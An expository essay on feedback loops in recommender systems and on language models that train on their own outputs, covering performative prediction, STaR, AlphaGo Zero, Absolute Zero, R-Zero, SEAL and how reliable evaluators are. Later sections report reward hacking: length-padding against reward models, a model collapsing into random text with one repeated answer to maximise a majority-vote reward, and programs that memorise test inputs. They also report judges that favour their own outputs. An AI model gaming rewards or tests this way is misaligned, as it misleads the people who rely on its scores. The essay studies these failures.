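A ranking system's choices affect what users do, and what users do becomes the data for its next choices. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, a 2026 paper on these feedback loops, warns that items the system rarely shows produce less data, which reinforces whatever bias kept them from being shown more often.

Monolith may contribute to this because, to save memory, it gives an item its own row only after the item has appeared a certain number of times. Liu and colleagues argue that the model can't learn much about rare items, so leaving them out hardly affects its accuracy. That is reasonable for average accuracy, but a new video may be rare only because the system hasn't shown it.

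Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a general theory of models that influence the data they are trying to predict. One of their examples is a bank that predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely. Ordinary learning theory assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with a distribution D(θ) that depends on θ, the parameters of the model in use. They call a model's average loss on the data that it brings about its performative risk:

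PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

A company that keeps retraining its model is doing something different from minimising this risk. Each time, it picks the model that would have done best on the data collected under the previous model:

next θ = the θ′ with the lowest average loss(z; θ′) over data z drawn from D(current θ)

If retraining returns the same model, that model is performatively stable, meaning that no other model does better on the data this one produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is measured for each model on the data that model would produce.

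Suppose a music site lists two songs, A and B, and puts the one with more plays first. Every visitor looks at the first song, and half of them also look at the second. Ten per cent of the people who look at A play it, and 12 per cent of those who look at B play it.

| Order | Plays of A per 100 visitors | Plays of B per 100 visitors |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 10 | 6 |
| B first | 5 | 12 |

If A is first on the opening day, the site records 10 plays for A and 6 for B, so A stays first, and the same happens every day after that. If B had started first, it would have stayed first, so both orders are stable. But if the loss is the share of visitors who don't play the top song, only the order with B first is optimal, because its loss is 88 per cent, compared with 90 per cent when A is first.

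Inverse propensity scoring would fix this, because dividing B's 6 plays by 0.5 gives 12. It would not help if the site showed only one song at a time, because B would have no plays to correct. The site would then have to show B to some visitors to try it out, as LinUCB does. The method would also fail if coming first made people like a song more, perhaps because their friends had heard it too.

The same kind of lock-in can appear in larger models. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes a simulated recommender that reached a skewed state and stayed there in later rounds. The simulation shows that such a loop can sustain itself, but it doesn't show how often this happens on real sites.

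### Can retraining or low regret prevent this?

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges quickly to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upwards by at least a minimum amount everywhere) and a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. They also show that under similar conditions every stable model is close to every optimal one. The music site doesn't meet the conditions, because a single extra play can swap the two songs and halve the audience of the one that moves down.

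The regret guarantees of online learning don't solve the problem either. If the site treats the recorded plays as each song's result, putting A first every day incurs no regret, because B's record is worse each day. Regret bounds hold even for losses that the learner's own models helped to cause. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that if a learner has low average regret, picking at random from the models it has used gives an approximately stable mixture, however its models affect the data. But a stable mixture, such as always putting A first on the music site, need not be a good one.

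It is also unclear whether companies should aim for the optimal model. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a forecast pushes the outcome in the predicted direction. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening when the forecast is 50 per cent, and that chance rises by one percentage point for every five points added to the forecast. Retraining settles on a forecast of 75 per cent, and the event then happens 75 per cent of the time. A forecast of 83 per cent has a lower average squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188), even though the event then happens only 77 per cent of the time. Its error is lower because the higher forecast makes the outcome more certain and therefore easier to predict. A recommender could similarly reduce its error by making its users more predictable, which they might not want.

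### How far a ranking system produces its own data

Unlike the spam filter that learns from clicks, a ranking system helps produce its own training data, because users would have clicked differently if it had ranked the results differently.

The size of that part depends on how much the system controls what people see. It had no control over Yahoo's random sample, where chance picked the stories, but it has a great deal on a site that shows one item at a time, since an item it never picks gets no feedback. A company can reduce the system's influence by choosing items at random on some visits, and the Yahoo results suggest that this would lose few clicks. Random selection got about 44 per cent fewer clicks than LinUCB's best estimates, so using it on 1 per cent of visits would reduce total clicks by about 0.4 per cent.

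A system of this kind can influence the sample it learns from, but it doesn't write the items it ranks. Editors chose the pool of stories at Yahoo, so even a perfect version of LinUCB could only have found the best of those stories for each reader. X's feed draws on a far larger pool that no editor assembles, but its ranking model still can't recommend a post that no account has published.

Users also supply the feedback these systems learn from. The model behind X's feed scores every post before the user sees it, but those scores predict the user's reaction rather than judge the model's own work. In Monolith, the training labels come from what users actually did. If a recommender trained on its own predicted likes as though they were real ones, it would be self-training in the older sense.

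Users still have limited control over the verdicts, because they can judge only what they see. A visitor to the music site who never looks below the first song can refuse to play A, but can't tell the site that they would have liked B.

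## How a system trains on its own outputs

Unlike a ranking system, which chooses among items that people have written, a self-training system writes its own candidates, and an evaluator determines which ones the system learns from. The four main designs differ in what the system supplies besides the candidates.

| Design | Tasks | Candidates | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels | Unlabelled data from outside | The model's labels | The model's own confidence |
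| Filtered solutions | Problems from outside | The model's solutions | An answer key from outside |
| Self-play | Positions from the program's own games | The program's moves | The rules of the game |
| Self-written tasks or data | Usually the model's own | The model's answers or training texts | A code runner, a majority vote or questions from outside |

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement broadly enough to allow outside verifiers and teacher models, provided that the loop runs without continuous human labelling. *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) places systems that handle images and text on a single scale from L0, where people collect all the data, to L5, where the model generates and curates everything. A single scale can't show whether the model judges its own outputs,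 which happens even in pseudo-labelling, the simplest design in the table, but not when a program plays millions of games against itself.

### Pseudo-labels

Pseudo-labelling is self-training in the older, narrow sense. In its usual form, the model trains only on the labels it is most confident about.

Training on its own outputs can teach a model something new, because unlabelled examples show which features occur together. Suppose a spam filter has learned from labelled mail that "lottery" is a strong sign of spam, and many unlabelled messages with that word also contain "claim code". After training on its own labels for these messages, the filter can catch a message that contains "claim code" but not "lottery", even though nobody has labelled such a message.

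Mistakes spread in the same way. Suppose people have labelled ten messages containing "invoice", and nine of them happened to be spam. The filter estimates a 90 per cent chance that any message with this word is spam, and its engineers let it train on its own labels when it is at least 90 per cent certain of them. A hundred unlabelled messages containing "invoice" then arrive, half of them from real suppliers. The filter labels them all as spam and adds them to its records. Now 109 of the 110 messages are labelled as spam, so its estimate rises to 99 per cent, even though 50 of the new labels are wrong.

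The error is now much harder to correct. Eight "not spam" reports would have brought the original estimate down to 50 per cent, but it now takes 108. A stricter threshold of 95 per cent would have prevented the problem at the start, but it makes no difference once the filter's own labels have raised its confidence to 99 per cent. Engineers could count each of the filter's labels as a tenth of a human one. The estimate would then drift more slowly, reaching 95 per cent instead of 99, but still in the wrong direction.

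### Keeping solutions that reach the right answer

If a problem has a known answer, engineers can use that answer, instead of the model's confidence, to choose which outputs to train on. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this in *STaR* to teach a language model to reason in writing. They had thousands of questions with answers but very few with worked solutions, which are expensive for people to write. For CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, they showed the model ten worked examples and had it write solutions to 9,741 training questions. They kept the solutions that ended in the right answer and trained the model further on them, which is called fine-tuning. The improved model then wrote a new set of solutions, and they repeated the process until its results stopped rising. To avoid overfitting, they started each round of fine-tuning from the original model.

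Zelikman and colleagues had their model attempt each question once, but many later methods use several attempts. For example, a model might attempt each of 100 problems eight times.

| Problems | Right attempts at each | Solutions kept |
|---|---|---|
| 40 easy | 6 of 8 | 240 |
| 40 medium | 2 of 8 | 80 |
| 20 hard | 0 of 8 | 0 |

The engineers keep 320 of the 800 solutions and fine-tune the model on them. Three-quarters of the 320 come from easy problems, which the model could usually solve already. Keeping at most two solutions per problem would fix this imbalance, leaving 80 solutions to easy problems and 80 to medium ones. If the model then gets better at the medium problems, it may also start to solve a few of the hard ones, and those solutions would enter the training set in the next round.

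A problem that the model never solves contributes nothing to training, and Zelikman and colleagues found that the loop eventually stalled for this reason. They addressed this by giving the model the right answer as a hint, asking it to reason towards that answer, and deleting the hint from the training example. For example, one question was where you put your grapes just before checking out. With the hint "grocery cart", it is easy to explain that the answer must be where shoppers put groceries before paying.

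The method worked well on GPT-J, a small model with 6 billion parameters. The model scored 72.5 per cent on CommonsenseQA, 12.5 points more than when it was fine-tuned to give answers without reasoning. A fine-tuned model 30 times as large scored 73.0 per cent. On sums with up to five digits, GPT-J scored 89.5 per cent after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3 per cent for a version trained without written reasoning.

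The filter checks only the final answer, so it also keeps lucky guesses. Suppose the 20 hard problems are multiple-choice questions with five options, and the model guesses at random. About 32 of its 160 attempts will be right, so 9 per cent of the kept solutions will contain worthless reasoning. With yes-or-no questions, about 80 attempts will be right, and the share will rise to 20 per cent. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that tasks where guessing often succeeds lead to poor reasoning.

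Making more attempts at each problem can increase the number a system appears to solve by guessing. On 20 multiple-choice problems with five options each, random guessing would appear to solve about four with one attempt per problem and about 17 with eight. Problems with open answers are safer, but wrong reasoning can still give the right result. For example, a pupil who adds instead of multiplying will get two times two right.

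Filtering also throws away the failed attempts, although they contain information too. *LongZero* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the standard recipe for reasoning, and this method learns from failures as well as successes. In a common version called GRPO, the model answers each problem several times, and training compares each score with the average for that problem:

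adjustment = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, a right answer to a medium problem in the example gets an adjustment of +1.73 and a wrong one gets −0.58. For an easy problem, the adjustments are +0.58 and −1.73. A right answer to a medium problem therefore counts three times as much as one to an easy problem. The hard problems still contribute nothing, because all eight scores are equal. Lucky guesses also remain a problem, because the verdict still depends on the final answer.

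### Playing against itself

Zelikman and colleagues based STaR partly on Expert Iteration, in which a fast "apprentice" learns to imitate a slower "expert" and is then used to build a better expert. STaR's expert is a fixed answer key, while the expert in AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2017, improves together with the apprentice.

AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. The idea of self-play was much older, and *SPADE* (2026), a paper on self-play for language models, cites TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s. AlphaGo Zero's apprentice is a neural network, and its expert is a search that uses the network to look ahead:

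1. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, along with an estimate of who will win.
2. The search runs 1,600 simulations, each following one line of play. It favours moves that have led to good positions or that the network rates highly, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried, much like the bonus in LinUCB.
3. The program chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one.
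4. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
5. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the search's counts and its estimates towards the actual result.

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The search runs 1,600 simulations and finds that A leads to bad positions, so it tries A 400 times, B 1,120 times and C 80 times. The network then trains towards those shares, which are 25, 70 and 5 per cent. In the next game, the search starts from better probabilities and can use the same number of simulations to look further ahead.

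The rules give a result only for finished games. The search ranks B higher partly because of the network's own estimates of the positions the search reaches, so the network is learning partly from its own output. But those estimates can't stay wrong for long, because training also compares them with the results of real games. The program generates its own tasks, since every position comes from its play against an opponent of equal strength.

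The first version of AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

AlphaGo Zero also had a gate. After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far, and it took over generating the training games only if it won more than 55 per cent. A network that was no better than the old one would pass by luck about 2 per cent of the time. A slightly better network, one that would win 52 per cent of games in the long run, would pass only about one time in ten. The latest network kept training even after it failed a match, so the gate controlled only which network produced the data.

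DeepMind removed this match from the successor, AlphaZero, which learned chess and shogi as well as Go. AlphaZero keeps a single network and always uses the latest version to generate games. AlphaZero won about 60 per cent of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. The systems also differed in other ways, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of removing the match, but AlphaZero clearly could play extremely well without it. The rules still determined the result of every game, so if the network became worse, its games would expose its errors.

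### Writing programming puzzles

Playing Go keeps producing new positions, but once a language model has worked through its training problems, someone has to write more. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model both write programming puzzles and solve them.

The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. For example, a program might reverse a list and then drop the first item, so the input 1, 2, 3 gives 2, 1. This can become three kinds of puzzle, in which the solver has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program from examples. In the second kind, Python checks the solver's input by running the program on it, so 1, 2, 9 is also a correct answer. In the third, the solver sees only half of the examples and Python tests its program on the rest, which makes it harder to pass by memorising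 the examples it saw.

Python also acts as a gate. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden software packages or give different outputs when run twice.

A model that sets its own puzzles could easily make them trivial, so Zhao and colleagues give it a higher reward for puzzles it fails more often. The reward is 1 minus its success rate, but puzzles it always or never solves earn nothing. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different formula, 1 − 2 × |success rate − 1/2|, and subtracts a penalty for questions that resemble each other.

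| Success rate | Reward in Absolute Zero | Reward in R-Zero, before the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Zhao and colleagues say their reward favours moderate difficulty, but their formula gives the highest reward for puzzles that the solver almost always fails. This is safer than it would be in R-Zero because Python has verified that each puzzle has a correct answer.

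The best-known result is for a 7-billion-parameter model that already specialised in code. Its average score on coding and maths tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its size, which had been trained on 57,000 curated maths problems. But the earlier model had started from a general model, not a coding one. Zhao and colleagues also applied their method to that general model, and the gains they report imply an average of about 46.8, or 1.8 points below the earlier model. The lead therefore depends heavily on the choice of starting model.

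For their "zero data" training, Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it. But the model had already learned from a huge amount of human code and text. The gains depended heavily on this starting point, ranging from 13.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter coding model to 3.2 for the general model Llama 3.1 8B. Training the Llama model on human-curated maths problems instead raised its average by 4.5 points. People also chose Python, the three kinds of puzzle, the list of forbidden packages and the reward formula.

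### When a majority vote replaces Python

R-Zero uses maths questions written in ordinary language, so Python can't produce the answers. Huang and colleagues make two copies of a model, called the Challenger and the Solver. The Challenger writes 8,000 questions, the Solver answers each one ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label. The Solver then trains by reinforcement learning, scoring 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

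R-Zero also trains on pseudo-labels. Pseudo-labelling ordinarily keeps the labels with the highest confidence, but R-Zero keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers agree, because the Solver has little to learn from a question it always answers the same way. R-Zero therefore trains on questions where the vote is less certain and more likely to be wrong.

In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, three rounds raised the average maths score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 42.6 to between 49 and 50 (the paper gives slightly different final scores in different places). But the labels became less accurate as the questions became harder. When they compared the labels for 200 questions per round with GPT-4o's answers, which they treated as correct, the share of correct labels fell from 79 per cent to 69 and then 63.

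A separate check with Google's Gemini was less favourable. It also covered a fourth round and a version of R-Zero in which one model played both roles.

| Round | Correct labels, two models | Maths score | Correct labels, one model | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

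Most of the improvement came in the first round, and both versions eventually got worse. Huang and colleagues suspect that a single model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Absolute Zero also uses one model to write and answer the questions, but it checks the answers by running Python, so overconfidence can't make a wrong answer pass.

Wrong labels don't explain the whole decline. A 0.6-billion-parameter model started to get worse when 70.6 per cent of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 48.8 per cent. Huang and colleagues think a more fundamental cause may be the loss of variety from training a model only on its own outputs.

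### Writing the training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a model writes the text for its own fine-tuning. The researchers give the model a passage and prompt it to list the passage's implications, which they call a self-edit. They fine-tune the model on this text, then ask it questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. If a self-edit leads to better answers than the alternatives, they train the model to write more self-edits like it.

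The model's candidate output is a small training set, which is judged by how well the model performs after learning from it. The passages and questions both come from outside the system.

| Training material for one passage | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's implications, before SEAL training | 39.7% |
| The passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
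| The passage and the model's implications, after SEAL training | 47.0% |

After the model learned to write useful notes, it scored 7.3 points higher than with its ordinary notes, and the new notes were about as good as those of GPT-4.1, a far larger model. With 200 passages at once, the advantage over GPT-4.1's notes was bigger, at 43.8 per cent against 39.4.

In a second experiment, SEAL chose how to transform the examples in visual puzzles and which training settings to use. It succeeded in 29 of 40 trials (72.5 per cent), compared with 8 of 40 (20 per cent) before it had learned to choose. The test was small, with five trials on each of eight puzzles, and Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that were solvable with the right settings. A configuration designed by people succeeded every time.

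SEAL is slow because scoring a self-edit means fine-tuning and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round of 50 passages with five self-edits each would take two to three hours if the self-edits were scored one at a time. The model also gradually forgets earlier passages as it learns new ones.

Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own test questions while it can still see the passage. This would let SEAL learn from text that nobody has written questions for, but would also remove the outside check on whether the model had understood the passage. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code that changes the system, whereas SEAL fills in a fixed template and can choose only training data and settings.

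### Successors in 2026

Several newer systems extend Absolute Zero's approach to other tasks. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a model writes questions that require several web searches, and a second copy of the model learns to answer them with a search engine. The paper reports results that match or exceed those of agents trained on human-written questions. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, a Coder, which writes programs that draw pictures for the questions. Earlier systems for images typically needed some real pictures to start from.

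*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) has a model write planning problems in words, together with code that lets an optimisation program solve them. The model then has to rebuild the code from the words alone. The optimisation program reliably solves the problem in the code, but it can't check whether the words describe the same problem. If they don't, the model may be marked wrong even when it understands the words perfectly.

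Some tasks have no reliable check. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, discards any task whose completion it can't verify and gives no reward to the model that proposed it. *J-Zero* (2026) instead trains a judge alongside the Challenger and the Solver, with help from preference pairs supplied in advance. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) records the causes of recurring errors and writes new questions about them. The related systems it reviews get their verdicts from different sources. Agent0, for example, relies on majority votes, while SPICE takes its questions and reference answers from documents.

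In one of the most ambitious successors, *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B to do a small part of AI research by proposing changes to how other language models are built and trained. Testing a proposal properly means training a model with it. The researchers estimate that reinforcement learning would need 25,600 such tests at 45 GPU-hours each, or more than a million GPU-hours, costing over $16 million.

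They therefore had another language model predict how well each proposal would work, using records of 100 real experiments. Periodically, they tested some of the proposals it rated highest and added the results to the records. Without new results, the predictions eventually became worse than random.

On tasks it hadn't trained on, the model's proposals for conventional language models reduced the loss 2.6 times as much on average as GPT-6-sol's did, but 39 per cent of its proposals made the target model worse. The model learns to improve other models and doesn't apply its proposals to itself, so this isn't quite self-training of the whole system.

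### The same multiplication as Hedge

These systems look very different from an online learner that adjusts weights on a list of experts, but the arithmetic is often the same. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, describe a round of training on scored outputs like this:

new f(y|x) ∝ f(y|x) × w(score of y)

Here f(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to task x, and w turns a score into a weight. The symbol ∝ means we then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

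For filtering, w is 1 if an answer passes and 0 if it fails. For reinforcement learning, engineers often add a penalty for moving too far from the previous model, which they measure by the KL divergence, the average of ln(new probability / old probability) under the new model. Training then tries to maximise the average of

score − β × ln(new probability / old probability)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't bring any gain, so this quantity must be the same for every answer. If we call it c, then ln(new / old) = (score − c)/β, and therefore

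new probability = old probability × exp(score/β) × a constant

Hedge multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η × loss). If we treat a score as a negative loss and set η to 1/β, the two rules are identical.

Suppose a model answers a question with A half of the time and with B and C a quarter of the time each. Only B is right, so it scores 1 and the others score 0. If β is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, B's weight doubles, and the new probabilities of A, B and C are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. The three experts' shares in the Hedge example went from the same starting values to the same final values in the second round, when only B avoided a loss.

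A filter would raise B straight to 100 per cent. It works like the Halving Algorithm, so a single false verdict can eliminate the right answer.

The formula describes the target of training, which a real model only approximates. Song and colleagues show that the gain from a round is at least the gain from reweighting minus the error in copying the reweighted distribution. A neural network also uses the same parameters for every task, so learning from one problem changes its answers to others, whereas Hedge keeps a separate weight for each expert. The match is inexact in other ways too, since STaR restarts from the original model, GRPO rescales the scores for each problem, and AlphaGo Zero trains towards counts from its search. But the close match for filtering and for KL-regularised reinforcement learning is enough to show that the update rule can't distinguish online learning from self-training.

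What separates them is where the candidates and the scores come from. In the usual form of Hedge, people list the experts, and every expert gets a score in every round. A self-training model generates its own candidates, and only the answers it happens to produce get scores. Each update therefore also changes which candidates will appear next. If an answer has a probability of one in a thousand, eight attempts will produce it less than 1 per cent of the time, and training can't reward it until it appears. (Whether this lets a model gain abilities that it lacked at the start is a separate question.)

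A model that generates its own candidates can still get their scores from outside. STaR's answer key, Python in Absolute Zero and the rules of Go all supply information that the model didn't produce. Users of a coding assistant also supply such information when the assistant trains on whether they accept its code. In pseudo-labelling and R-Zero, the model produces both the candidates and the scores.

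Hedge's mathematical guarantee limits regret as measured by whatever losses the learner receives, even if those losses are wrong. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 50 per cent of the time, the right answer 30 per cent and another wrong answer 20 per cent. A majority vote will tend to choose the first answer as the label. With the same β as before, one update raises that answer to 67 per cent and reduces the right one to 20 per cent. The model's agreement with its own label has risen by 17 points, but its accuracy against an answer key has fallen by 10.

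## Who or what judges the outputs

An evaluator can mislead any system that trains on its own outputs, as in that example, but some evaluators are much easier to fool than others.

### Five kinds of evaluator

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from most to least reliable: formal verifiers such as proof checkers, tests that run a program, learned judges, and signals from the model itself, such as its confidence. In the papers they surveyed, systems with more reliable evaluators generally improved more, though they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. They rank reward models and model judges equally, but the table lists them separately because they go wrong in different ways.

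| Evaluator | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker or rules of a game | Whether every step is valid, or who won | Whether the formal statement or the game captures what people want |
| Test suite | Whether a program gives the expected results on chosen inputs | Errors on all other inputs |
| Reward model | Whether people would probably rate the output highly | Flaws in outputs unlike the ones people rated |
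| Model judge | Whether a language model approves of the output | Errors that the judge would make too |
| Agreement among the model's own answers | Whether the model usually gives this answer | Errors that the model makes consistently |

A proof checker without bugs accepts no false proofs, but it verifies only the property that engineers specify. If they want a program that sorts lists but ask only for a proof that its output is always in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement. Most tasks also have no formal version, and in Chen and colleagues' ranking, the most reliable evaluators cover the fewest tasks.

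A test would expose the empty list, but tests cover only the inputs somebody included. If a suite tests sorting on only three lists, a program that stores the sorted versions of those lists will pass even if it can't sort any others.

A reward model is a neural network that learns from human ratings to predict how people would rate a new output. Suppose raters preferred long answers because these usually contained more facts. The reward model may then give high scores to length itself, and a system trained on those scores can learn to write long answers with few facts. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Gao and colleagues that true quality first rises and then falls as training optimizes harder for a learned reward.

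A model judge is a language model instructed to score or compare outputs. According to research that Chen and colleagues cite, such judges agree with people about 80 per cent of the time, but the order of the answers biases them, and they favour long answers and their own. Song and colleagues asked models to score their own answers from 1 to 10, and every model's most common score was 10. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues report that one AI reviewer accepted AI-written scientific papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones.

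A model's outputs can be judged by how well its own answers agree, which requires no outside information. This filters out occasional slips, but if the model makes the same mistake nine times out of ten, the majority answer will be wrong. Self-criticism has similar limits. In a study that Chen and colleagues describe, models from three companies revised their work over ten rounds without outside feedback, and the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent. A single outside check in the third round restarted their progress.

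### The generation-verification gap

Song and colleagues measure how much an evaluator can improve a model's outputs, which they call the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy after filtering or reweighting − accuracy before

In self-improvement, the same model writes the answers and judges them, though the definition also allows a different judge. Other measures of quality can replace accuracy.

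Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 40 per cent right. Its judge accepts 80 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones.

| | Written | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 400 | 320 |
| Wrong answers | 600 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 |

Of the 500 accepted answers, 320 are right, which is 64 per cent. The gap is therefore 24 points. The most the model could have gained was 60 points, so the relative gap is 24/60, or 0.40. (Song and colleagues calculate the relative gap for each question and then average, which gives the same result only if all the questions are equally hard.)

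The gap depends on the ratio between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. A judge that accepts 80 per cent of both has no gap. A stricter judge might accept 20 per cent of the right answers and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. From 400 right and 600 wrong answers, it would keep 80 right and 30 wrong, so 73 per cent of what it kept would be right. That is a higher share than the first judge would get. But the stricter judge rejects most of the right answers, so the model has to write many more answers to get the same amount of training data.

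The model can then train on the accepted answers and repeat the process. If training copies those answers perfectly, the model is right 64 per cent of the time after the first round. If the judge's errors were independent from round to round, a second round would raise this to 83 per cent and a third to 93. If the judge always gave the same verdict on the same answer, accuracy would stay at 64 per cent, because the model would now produce only answers that the judge had already accepted. Real judges fall somewhere between these extremes.

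### What Song and colleagues found

Song and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, all from 2024 or earlier. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. Depending on the method, it labelled the answer correct or incorrect, reasoned in writing before giving a verdict or a score, or compared answers in a knockout tournament.

On two sets of maths problems, the smallest models had a gap of zero or less with nearly every method, even though they could solve some of the problems. At least one exception was Qwen-2 with 0.5 billion parameters, which had a gap of 3.4 points when the researchers kept the answers it rated most likely to be correct. With methods that required written reasoning, its gap was under 1 point. For larger models, the relative gap generally grew with the computing power used in their original training, provided the judging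 method was stable.

The gap also depends on the task. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2 answered 41 per cent of trivia questions correctly, but its gap was below 0.3 points. Song and colleagues suggest that a model can't check a fact it hasn't learned. The same model solved only 9 per cent of 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles but had a gap of 17 points. The smaller versions had gaps of about zero on these puzzles, even though checking a sudoku is easy in principle.

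A stronger judge widens the gap, while a stronger writer narrows it because the remaining errors are harder to detect. Combining checks can also widen the gap. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2, requiring answers to pass two kinds of check gave a gap of 7.7 points, compared with 5.3 and 2.8 for each check alone.

When Song and colleagues repeated the process on four Qwen-1.5 models, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Larger models reached this point about as quickly as smaller ones. In the first round, the two smallest models improved by more than the gap could explain, because training had also taught them to put answers in the required format. Song and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the gap instead of the rise in test scores.

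The models' answers also became less varied. Song and colleagues measured this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. It rose over the rounds for small k but fell for large k. For example, a model with a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem will almost certainly solve it at least once in 100 attempts. If the judge keeps rejecting that unusual answer and its probability falls to 0.1 per cent, the model has only about a 10 per cent chance of producing it in 100 attempts.

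### Newer measurements

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this slowdown with a pair of equations. The model's ability to solve problems and its ability to pick good solutions both improve at a rate that depends on the gap between them. Solving improves faster, so the gap closes, and progress slows as it does:

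gap at time t = final gap + (starting gap − final gap) × exp(−ct)

where c sets the speed. If c is ln 2, the part of the gap that can close halves with every pass through the training data, and after five passes only about 3 per cent of it is left. Sun and colleagues report that several models follow such curves. They also find that a limited amount of outside data helps about equally whenever it enters the process.

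These results are weaker evidence about accuracy than they may appear. Sun and colleagues measure ability by the probability the model assigns to its answers, so a higher probability for a wrong answer counts as improvement. Their method also creates part of the gap, because the verifier picks the answer with the highest probability under the model from those that pass its check.

A newer study complicates the result on trivia. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to recognise the facts as true before they could produce them. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the old ones before they lost the ability to recognise them.

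Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor recognise facts with little coverage. They could only recognise facts with more coverage, and could both recognise and produce facts with still more.

The main comparison by Davidson and colleagues doesn't show that a model can improve by filtering its own answers to trivia questions. In that comparison, models had to accept a correct fact and reject a false one that the researchers supplied, whereas Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers. A model may reject a false basketball score from someone else and still accept its own wrong guess.

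Models are also unreliable judges of facts that have changed. After Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a new answer, the models produced it but still accepted the old answer as correct too. A judge like this would let outdated answers into the training data even when the model writing new answers had stopped producing them.

### When majority vote is the reward

The clearest test of a model's agreement with itself is to make that agreement the only reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model attempted each maths problem 32 times, and its most common answer served as the label, as in R-Zero.

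At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate on three held-out tests as before training. On two of the three training sets, its peak matched that of a model trained with the true answers. On the third, DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it reached about 75 per cent of the final performance of a model trained with the true answers.

But training on DAPO also led to a collapse. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward suddenly rose. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. All 32 attempts at a problem then agreed, so the model received the full reward. Training on one of the easier sets also collapsed after more than two passes through the data.

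A reward with no information about the truth helped partly because a model's most common answer is often right even when many of its individual attempts are wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single problem, this kind of reward drives the probability of the most common answer towards 100 per cent, whether or not that answer is right.

| Problems | Chance of a right answer at first | Most common answer | Chance after training |
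|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60% | The right one | 100% |
| 40 | 20% | A wrong one | 0% |
| All 100 | 44% | | 60% |

Average accuracy rises by 16 points, but the model can no longer solve any of the 40 harder problems. Training has made its answers more consistent without correcting any majority answer that was wrong.

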